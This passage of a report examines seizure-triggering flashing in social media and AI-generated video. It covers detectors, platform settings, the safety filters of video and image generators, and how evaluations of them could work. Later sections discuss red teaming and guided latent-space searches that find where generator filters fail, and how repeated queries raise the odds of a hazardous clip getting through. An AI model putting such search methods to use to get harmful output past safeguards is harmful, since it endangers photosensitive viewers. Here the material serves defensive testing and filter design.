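Proving intent may be harder. The New Statesman describes a woman who had a seizure after seeing a GIF of a cat. The person who posted it meant no harm and deleted it when she and her friends asked. Posting the GIF would not be an offence under section 183, and neither would posting a flashing generated clip just to attract views. The law may deter deliberate attackers, but viewers need other protection from accidental exposure.

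### How a detector checks a clip

A detector that applies the published limits on flashing typically works as follows:

1. It converts the colours in each frame to luminance, usually for many small areas of the picture.
2. It follows the luminance of each area over time and looks for the opposing changes that make up a flash.
3. It adds up the areas that flash at the same time and compares the total with the area limit.
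4. It counts the flashes in every one-second period, including periods that begin partway through a second on the clock.
5. It checks separately for changes to or from saturated red.
6. If the rules cover patterns, it looks for regular stripes or similar shapes and measures their contrast, number and area.

In the second step, a detector has to compare luminance at the turning points, where brightening gives way to darkening or the reverse, because comparing only neighbouring frames can miss a flash. Suppose the luminance of one area over six frames is 40, 55, 70, 85, 60 and 40 cd/m². It never rises by more than 15 between neighbouring frames, which is below the limit of 20. But it rises by 45 in total and then falls by 45, so the sequence contains one flash.

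The best-known tools serve different users. The Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool (PEAT), from the University of Maryland's Trace R&D Center, checks recordings against the web accessibility rules. The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyser, long used in television, checks patterns as well as flashes. IRIS, which the games company Electronic Arts released as open-source software in 2023, helps developers check games.

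These tools are most useful to producers who can still correct a clip, and they help viewers only if someone runs the check before publication. The Trace R&D Center's *D2* describes a project to build an open-source version of PEAT. In it, the researcher J. Bern Jordan says there is a "real shortage" of accurate tools. He suggests that social media companies could use the new version to screen uploads, and that a video player could eventually use its results to warn viewers where a hazard begins.

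### How Apple's algorithm dims flashing video

Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) describes an algorithm that works while a video is playing, for people who have turned the feature on. It does not count flashes. Instead, it estimates the risk that flickering will cause discomfort:

1. It calculates the average luminance of the whole frame as a fraction of the screen's maximum.
2. It estimates the brightness to which the viewer's eyes have adapted, using a running average that gives more weight to recent frames.
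3. It divides the frame's luminance by the adapted level and subtracts 1 to get the contrast. A frame twice as bright as the adapted level has a contrast of 1.
4. It passes the sequence of contrasts through filters that respond most strongly to the flicker rates that people see best. It chooses the filters to suit the frame rate, the size of the picture and its brightness.
5. It combines the recent filter responses into a single measure and converts this to a risk score from 0 to 100.
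6. It resets the score to zero if the change looks like a single step, because an ordinary cut between scenes can be abrupt without causing discomfort.

If the score is high enough, the algorithm reduces the picture's contrast and brightness:

*L*out = *f*L × (*a* + *f*C × (*L*in − *a*))

Here *L*in and *L*out are a pixel's luminance before and after dimming, and *a* is the adapted level. The contrast factor *f*C pulls light and dark pixels towards the adapted level, and the brightness factor *f*L darkens everything. The following values come from Apple's formulas and default settings:

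| Risk score | Contrast factor | Brightness factor | Share of the original luminance difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

Suppose the adapted level is 0.4 and a pixel alternates between 0.2 and 1.0. At a risk score of 50, the bright value falls to about 0.28, while the dark value rises only to 0.21. At a score of 100, every pixel becomes the same grey and the picture disappears. It returns gradually over a few seconds once the flashing stops.

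Apple demonstrates the algorithm on an artificial clip that alternates between bright and dark frames. The score quickly reaches 100, and the dimming removes most of the contrast after the first few flashes. Those first flashes get through because the algorithm cannot examine frames before they arrive. Dimming the rest still shortens the viewer's exposure, which should help if the danger builds up over time.

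Averaging luminance over the whole frame saves computation but understates changes in only part of it. If a quarter of the screen changes by 100 cd/m² and the rest stays the same, the average changes by only 25 cd/m². The algorithm also has no separate test for saturated red or for patterns, so it could underestimate the risk from two alternating colours of similar luminance.

Apple based the filters on measurements of how well people see flicker, and found that they roughly matched discomfort ratings from one experiment. The paper gives examples of the algorithm's results, but reports no error rate for a collection of clips and no test with photosensitive people. It therefore shows that the method can greatly reduce flashing, but not how many seizures it would prevent.

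### Detectors for GIFs and social media

Apple's algorithm reduces any flashing that reaches the screen. South, Saffo and Borkin (2021), in *Detecting and defending against seizure-inducing GIFs in social media*, designed a browser extension for the sites where attacks have occurred. They interviewed photosensitive people and examined how attackers had exploited oversights in existing protections. Their prototype detects and disarms hazardous GIFs and videos.

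South and colleagues tested the extension on simulated GIFs and GIFs from social media, and measured how common hazardous GIFs were on popular platforms. Testing on both kinds is sound because researchers know exactly what a simulated GIF contains, so they can easily tell when the detector is wrong, while real GIFs include camera movement, captions and cuts that a simulation may leave out.

*FlashGuard* (Pendyala, 2025) measures changes in colour as well as brightness. The program uses CIELAB, a way of describing colours in which equal numerical distances are meant to look about equally large to people. It samples a grid of 50 by 50 points and estimates how quickly the colour changes at each point. On a 1,024 by 768 pixel screen, it therefore examines 99.7% fewer points than a program that checks every pixel.

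Pendyala generated 1,000 ten-second videos with different flashing backgrounds and shapes, and used PEAT to label each one as risky or safe. The detector learned from 800 of them. In a test on 200 videos, its verdict matched PEAT's for 160, or 80%:

| PEAT's verdict | FlashGuard flagged it | FlashGuard passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky (100 videos) | 86 | 14 |
| Safe (100 videos) | 26 | 74 |

Half of the test videos were hazardous, but such clips are presumably much rarer in an ordinary feed. If 1 clip in 100 were hazardous and the error rates stayed the same, a feed of 10,000 clips would produce 86 correct warnings and 2,574 false alarms, so only about 3% of the flagged clips would be hazardous. Viewers might tolerate a filter that slightly dims harmless clips this often, but they would not tolerate one that blocks them.

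FlashGuard dims flashing areas and blends each frame with the average colour of the previous 15. In 200 high-risk videos, this reduced the number of frames in which PEAT detected flashing by 92%. The remaining 8% could still make some videos fail, so the figure does not mean that 92% of the videos became safe.

Pendyala argues that the web rules should cover more kinds of colour change, but this experiment cannot show that they need to. PEAT applies the existing rules, so a detector trained on its results learns to reproduce them, including any mistakes. To show that the rules miss dangerous colour changes, researchers would need clinical evidence of how photosensitive people respond to them.

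Other projects have made tools for viewers themselves. *Flikcer* (2021) is a browser extension and website that removes flashes from videos and keeps a record of the videos it has processed so that it can handle them faster next time. The Epilepsy Society's *Can artificial intelligence stop the harsh reality of internet trolling?* describes unFlash, a plug-in to which the charity's staff can report flashing images sent by trolls. These reports could supply the real attack images that artificial test sets lack, though at first only selected users could install the plug-in.

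### Where detectors fail or disagree

Two tools can give different results for the same clip because they apply different rules, such as the broadcast and web limits on flashing area. A result is hard to interpret without knowing the tool's rules and assumed screen size.

Jordan's case study of a GIF of a spinning beacon light shows how much display size matters. PEAT found no hazard at the GIF's original size, but when he tripled the size, the GIF exceeded the limits for both luminance flashes and red flashes. A website that enlarges an uploaded GIF after approving it needs to check it again.

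GIFs that are harmless on their own can also be hazardous together. Jordan warns that the flashing areas of looping GIFs can add up when they appear close to each other. A platform that checks each upload separately would not detect this, but the viewer's device can check the whole screen, including advertisements and neighbouring posts.

Interactive graphics create a similar problem, because the user partly controls what appears. *Photosensitive accessibility for interactive data visualizations* found that risk scores varied significantly with the person using the graphic. The researchers tested 1,132 interactive and animated graphics, according to Northeastern Global News. The paper proposes focusing on features the designer can control. This would give more consistent results but could miss a hazard that only an unusual user would trigger.

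Because a live stream has no finished recording to check, Freeman (2025), in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*, proposes holding back each short segment until it passes a detector's check. This delays the stream only for viewers who have turned the filter on. In a test with a webcam and one-second segments, the added delay was about one second. When the camera picked up a strobe light, the filtered video appeared to pause until the flashing stopped.

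A one-second delay lets the detector examine a whole segment before anyone sees it, which could prevent the early exposure that Apple's method permits. The delay would be acceptable for watching a concert but annoying in a conversation. Freeman's detector was a simple demonstration that looked for strobing at 10 or more flashes a second, well above the limit of three. The test therefore shows that the delivery system works but gives little evidence of how accurately it would protect viewers.

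Even a perfect check would not protect the very sensitive people who respond to flashing within the limits. The stricter of the two web criteria would remove some of this flashing. People who need more protection could raise the strength of an adjustable filter, but it would then alter more harmless video.

### Platform settings and the experience of users

Many platforms let people turn off autoplay, so videos start only when the viewer presses play. This can prevent unexpected exposure, but it does not show whether a video is safe. The Channel's *Being Safe on Social Media* notes that YouTube's autoplay setting only stops the next video from starting. MDN's *Accessibility* explains that Firefox users can block all animated images, which protects them more thoroughly but also removes harmless animations.

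In 2020, TikTok introduced a more selective option that stops videos from playing if TikTok has identified them as a photosensitivity risk. According to Freeman, the option apparently does not cover live streams.

Moderation after publication is a weak substitute for checking images before they are published. The Epilepsy Society complained to X, formerly Twitter, about a flashing post after a user reported that it had given her partner a seizure. X found that the post did not violate its policies. It pointed to its autoplay setting and said it blocks GIF results for searches of "seizure". Neither measure stops someone from uploading a flashing video under an ordinary description.

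Williams, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Not Only Annoying but Dangerous*, surveyed 38 photosensitive social media users, including people who experience migraine, nausea or dizziness as well as those who have seizures. Thirty-six encountered triggering material at least sometimes, and eight said someone had deliberately sent them dangerous GIFs. Half had tried to report dangerous content but could not find a suitable category on any platform.

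These figures can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are among all photosensitive people, because those who have had problems may be more likely to answer the survey. But the survey did find practical failures that a count of seizures would miss. Twenty-two participants knew about autoplay settings, and seven reported that the settings had returned to their defaults after an update. Someone who had turned autoplay off could lose that protection without noticing.

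In five workshops, Williams and colleagues also asked 18 design students to sketch better protections. The most common ideas were warning levels that viewers could adjust, better ways to report content, and filters that cover or dim the screen. A conflict with platforms' business model also emerged in the workshops, because advertisements that play automatically bring in money but can expose photosensitive viewers before they choose to watch anything.

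## What makers of image and video generators test and filter

A company that runs an image generator can check every picture or clip before anyone sees it. OpenAI and Google have published safety documents that describe such checks, mostly for sexual content, violence, hate and the misuse of real people's likenesses. None of these documents has a category for flashing, visual discomfort or images that are hard to look away from.

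### OpenAI's filter results

A system card is a company's account of a model's risks and the tests it ran. For OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to provoke harmful videos. It ran them through a version of Sora 2, its video generator, that does not refuse requests. It then graded the videos and measured how well its filters told harmful ones from harmless ones:

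| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Neither column is very informative alone, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% in the first. The self-harm filter caught the highest share of harmful videos, but it blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, compared with 0.9% for extremism and hate. The figures describe Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

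OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two image models, Sunburst and Flare. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, Sunburst showed an unsafe image 1.09% of the time and Flare 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

These rates are low partly because most of the prompts led to a safe image. The share of unsafe cases caught is a better measure of the filters. For Sunburst, the filters blocked 21.9% of the prompts and missed 1.09%, so they caught about 95% of the unsafe cases. The share was above 99% for sexual content but only 78% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The true shares may be lower, because OpenAI refuses some requests before making an image, and some of those requests might not have produced an unsafe image.

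Sunburst showed no unsafe images for extremism, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If so, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI published no results for harmless prompts this time, so outsiders cannot tell how often the filters block legitimate pictures. OpenAI cautions that its findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts. Its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the next version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

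### Google's filters and tests

Google Cloud's guidelines for Veo, Google's video generator, list 12 filter categories: children, celebrities, dangerous content, hate, prohibited content, third-party content, sexual content, toxicity, violence, vulgarity, general safety violations and "other". The filters check requests and finished videos. The guidelines give no catch rates or false-alarm rates.

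Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives more detail about its testing methods than its results. Its *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that tests revealed violations of its content policies and that the laboratory addressed specific problems before launch. A group outside the development team ran some of the tests. The *Veo 3 Tech Report* adds that the data for these tests is "strictly held out", meaning the developers do not use it to build the model. This is good practice, but the laboratory also uses lessons from the tests in training. If it reuses the same data for many versions, the model may gradually adapt to the test.

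For a later model, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. Outsiders can't tell how often either model fails, because neither has a published failure rate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for a newer video model, distinguishes deliberate misuse from failures during ordinary use. Accidental flashing would belong to the second group. Someone who asks for a concert or a thunderstorm might get a clip that exceeds the limits on flashing, without wanting the flashing or noticing it. A filter that checks only the request would be unlikely to block it.

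### What the categories leave out

Companies may run checks that they don't publish, and Google's "other" category could cover almost anything. Outsiders therefore can't verify from these documents whether the companies screen for flashing.

The Sora app had the closest thing to a safeguard for attention. By default, OpenAI limited how long teenagers could scroll without a break, and parents could choose a feed that was not personalised. Both measures applied to the feed, and OpenAI describes no test of whether the videos themselves were unusually hard to stop watching.

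Academic tests often use categories from company policies, so they can miss harms that the policies omit. *VPA-Guard* (2026), a benchmark for generators that animate a still picture, follows OpenAI's usage policies and a list of hazards from Meta. Its seven categories include violence, self-harm, animal abuse and discrimination, but none covers flashing.

*T2VSafetyBench* (2024) has a category for disturbing content. Of the four video generators it tested, Gen2 had the lowest risk in that category, while Pika and Open-Sora had almost no defences. But the category appears to concern what a video depicts, so a striped pattern or a lotus seed head would probably pass as safe.

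One benchmark, *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does cover videos that could trigger photosensitive epilepsy. It tested seven video generators with 780 prompts in 13 risk categories, and counted these videos under physical harm. The four open-source generators refused none of the prompts. Luma and Amazon's Nova Reel blocked many requests for sexual content but allowed most requests in the physical harm category.

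However, the benchmark did not measure flashing. The language model GPT-4o judged each video from ten still frames spread evenly over its length, or one every half-second in a five-second clip. A light that flashes four times a second would be at the same point in its cycle in every frame, so all ten frames could look identical even though the clip exceeds the limit of three flashes a second. GPT-4o could recognise a strobe light in a still frame but could not count its flashes. Two researchers who reviewed a sample of its verdicts agreed with 77% of those on physical harm, compared with about 86% overall.

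No published study appears to have searched an image generator for flashing video. Potter and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand with help from a language model, and did not use the results to search for worse clips.

### Why a frame-by-frame filter misses flashing

*TrajShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for video generators, expresses the usual frame-by-frame check as a formula:

*R* = max *S*(*v*ₜ)

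Here *v*ₜ is frame *t*, *S* is 1 if that frame is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and *R* is the verdict on the whole video. A single unsafe frame makes *R* equal 1. But every frame of a flashing video may be harmless on its own, in which case *R* is 0.

Checking more frames does not solve this if the filter ignores their order. Cao, Ding and colleagues point out in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) that such a filter gives a clip the same score as a shuffled version of it. For example, shuffling the frames of a scene that slowly brightens from night to day could make it flash many times a second, and the filter would not detect the difference.

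A flash detector like those broadcasters use avoids the problem because it tracks luminance through every frame in order. A generator could also attach the detector's results to the clip. *Flikcer*, for instance, lists the times of possible seizure triggers in a video.

### How testers look for failures

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. OpenAI used outside testers for Sora 2 and adjusted its prompt filters, thresholds and lists of blocked words in response to their findings. Google DeepMind used specialist teams and automated red teaming for Gemini Omni Flash.

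In 2023, a project called Adversarial Nibbler began inviting members of the public to submit prompts that look innocent but lead an image generator to produce something unsafe. A large and varied group is likely to think of problems that a company's own staff would miss. But this approach depends on people noticing the harm, and most people would see nothing dangerous in a flashing clip. It would be wrong to recruit photosensitive volunteers to test such clips.

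Software can search more systematically. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, describe a program called ATLAS that maps whole regions of a generator's latent space where the images cause a failure. In their experiments, the failure was a mistake by an image classifier, such as labelling a stingray as a great white shark, and the images posed no danger to viewers. The program works as follows:

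1. It makes images from random latent vectors and scores each one by how strongly the classifier prefers the wrong label.
2. It fits a model that predicts this score for latent vectors it has not tried.
3. It corrects the predictions with a second model, which learns the first one's errors from a separate set of images.
4. It picks some small regions at the predicted edge of the failures and others well inside.
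5. It tests new images from those regions, updates its predictions and repeats until it has used up its budget.

Gibson and colleagues gave every method 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of labels. Against a classifier trained to resist such attacks, ATLAS found failures for every pair, with an average of 115. Random sampling found failures for only 55% of the pairs, with an average of 15. Another method, SignHunter, found more failures than ATLAS, with an average of 195, but they were more tightly clustered and covered only 85% of the pairs.

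A varied set of failures can reveal a cause that a single example would not. All the stingrays that ATLAS found for the shark label appeared in open ocean, so the classifier was probably relying on the background. If a tester replaced the classifier with a flash detector, the failures might involve stage lighting or emergency vehicles, and the developer would know what to fix. The tester would need to keep the set of failures confidential.

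A region the map leaves unmarked may still be unsafe. On three artificial test problems with 100 dimensions, ATLAS identified only 19% to 41% of the points that should have counted as failures. Of the points it marked as failures, 53% to 61% were correct.

### What an average error rate hides

Suppose that one clip in 1,000 from a video generator is hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous clips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These invented error rates are close to some of OpenAI's results for Sora 2. For every million clips:

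| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the flagged clips are hazardous. Of every million clips, 50 are hazardous and pass the filter, so the passed clips look very safe.

Now suppose that one person generates 10,000 independent clips. The chance that at least one hazardous clip gets past the filter is:

1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

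Someone who searches through many images gives the filter many more chances to fail, even though the filter itself is no worse. An average error rate does not show how that risk accumulates.

A guided search needs far fewer clips. If it raised the hazardous share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, about 200 clips would give the same 39% chance. If it also moved towards a kind of clip that the filter catches only 80% of the time, about 50 would be enough. Cao and colleagues cite several published attacks on the safeguards of video generators, so testers should not assume a filter's error rate stays the same when someone adapts to it.

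Ordinary use can have the same effect on a larger scale, without anyone searching for harm. OpenAI says that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, according to The Next Web. At the invented rates, screening that many clips would produce 150,000 missed hazards and about 30 million false alarms every week.

### An evaluation for each response

A better evaluation would measure what a search can find with a fixed amount of effort. It would also need a held-out detector, one that the search never uses and so cannot adapt to. The three responses call for different measurements:

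| Response | Score that guides the search | Held-out detector | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured attention | Predicted clicks or viewing time | A model trained on different viewers | Short viewing sessions with consenting adults |
| Visual discomfort | A score computed from the pixels | A model trained on people's ratings, plus a detector for clusters of holes | Ratings from consenting adults who can stop at any time |
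| Seizure risk | Whether the clip exceeds the published limits on flashing | A second flash detector, written independently | None |

Testers should set the search budget before they start. Gibson and colleagues counted the images they used to correct ATLAS's predictions as part of its 650 queries, which made the comparison with other methods fairer. An evaluation of a generator should count images the same way, and give random sampling and plainly worded prompts the same budget. Otherwise a high score could come only from trying more images, or from output that an ordinary request would have produced.

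Testers should also report results at several points, such as after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. If the guiding score keeps rising but the held-out detector's score does not, that is a sign of over-optimisation.

In the filter example, even a sample of 10,000 random clips has a 61% chance of containing no missed hazards, so the filter would often look perfect. Such a result shows only that the rate of missed hazards is probably below about 3 in 10,000. A guided search that finds nothing does not support even that estimate, because its clips are not a random sample.

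Testers could measure attention by timing how long people watch when they are free to leave, and could ask them the next day whether they were glad they had watched. Sessions should have a time limit and exclude children.

Tests for discomfort should start with mild images and show each one briefly. Testers should exclude people with migraine or known photosensitivity, and set a stricter safety threshold because these people were not tested.

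Software should make every judgement about seizure risk, and nobody should watch a clip to see whether it causes a reaction. Testers can compare generators by counting how many clips exceed the limits, without searching for the most dangerous one. They can delete each failing clip once they have recorded what kind of scene it showed.

Images for the attention and discomfort tests should pass the checks for flashing and regular patterns before anyone sees them. Asking participants about epilepsy is not enough, because susceptible people may never have had a seizure.

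### Screening finished pictures and videos

A filter that examines the finished pixels does not depend on what the user asked for, so it can catch accidental hazards as well as deliberate ones. It is best suited to flashing, because software can check a clip against published limits with simple arithmetic. A false alarm also does little harm if the generator dims the flashing instead of blocking the clip. Because the filter works on a finished clip, it can correct even the first flash, which Apple's playback method cannot.

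Screening is less useful for discomfort, because even the best computed scores still differ too often from viewers' judgments. It is even less useful for attention, because what holds attention depends on the viewer and on what else is in the feed.

Some hazards need a large model to judge them, which takes time and computation. This is especially difficult for generators that stream video as they make it, because viewers see the beginning before the end exists. Cao and colleagues compared defences for one such generator, whose clips had 81 frames. None of the harms they tested involved flashing:

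| Defence | Harmful frames shown after an unsafe request | Harmless clips interrupted | Frames checked per harmless clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Image filter, two frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Image filter, every frame | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Video model, every segment | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Internal guard alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Internal guard that calls the video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

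The internal guard is a small model that reads the generator's intermediate calculations before the generator produces any pixels. When the guard's score crosses a threshold, the video model checks that segment of the clip, and the stream stops only if the video model confirms the harm. Running the video model on the same number of randomly chosen segments left 37.20 harmful frames, so most of the benefit comes from using the guard to select the segments.

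To set the threshold, Cao and colleagues recorded the guard's highest score on each of a set of harmless clips. With 99 clips, for example, setting the threshold at the 90th smallest score would give a similar harmless clip at most a 10% chance of triggering a check. An operator can therefore decide in advance how much checking to do.

The video model did much better than the image filter that checked every frame, probably in part because it processes a segment as a sequence. But the comparison favours the video model, because the same model also helped decide which frames counted as harmful. A blind check by 50 people found that this labelling caught 82.8% of the harm, so viewers may have seen more harm than the table shows.

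A flash detector added to such a system would have to carry its count over from one segment to the next. The segments average about 0.7 seconds, but the limit on flashes applies to any one-second period, so a detector that restarted with each segment could miss a sequence of flashes that spans two segments.

### Limiting repeated queries

A company can also limit how many images one person makes, or how much the system reveals about each attempt. In the filter example, a limit of 100 clips would reduce one person's chance of getting a hazardous clip past the filter from 39% to 0.5%. But if 100 people made 100 clips each, the chance that at least one of them received a hazardous clip would still be 39%.

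A limit on queries might have to be low to stop a guided search. ATLAS found its first failure after an average of 83 to 229 queries, depending on the classifier, and a method designed to find a single failure needed 36 to 102. Hazardous clips could be much rarer than a classifier's mistakes, so finding one may take more queries.

A strict limit would inconvenience film-makers, advertisers and anyone else who makes many versions of a picture. It would also obstruct outside testers, who need repeated queries to find problems, so a company would have to give them separate access.

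Hiding the filter's score is easier. A simple refusal gives a search much less information than a number that shows whether each attempt came closer, but honest users also learn less about why the system blocked their work. Neither measure prevents someone from scoring images with their own software, or from running a downloaded generator without any limit.

### Restricting what the generator can make

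The third option is to make hazardous images harder for the generator to produce. Google DeepMind filtered Veo 3's training videos for safety, and a developer could similarly remove footage that exceeds the limits on flashing. In the monkey experiments, the choice of generator strongly affected which images a search could find, so restricting the range of images a generator can produce can work even when someone is deliberately searching for harmful ones.

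Filtering out hazardous scenes would probably make the generator worse at harmless ones that resemble them, such as fireworks, lightning or a police car at night. Removing striped or high-contrast pictures to prevent discomfort would do more harm, since it would affect clothing, buildings and much abstract art. There may be no sensible restriction on attention-grabbing pictures, because the clear, bright pictures that people notice and remember are often just good ones.

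Deliberate restrictions are also hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. The generators that Potter and colleagues tested produced fewer harmful videos when the researchers made the wording of their requests more complicated, apparently because the generators could not follow the new wording. This protection is likely to disappear as generators improve, so developers would need to repeat their tests with every new version.

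The main advantage of a restricted range is that it still applies when people run a downloaded generator on their own computers, where the company's filters and query limits do not. But the range has to be right before release, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.
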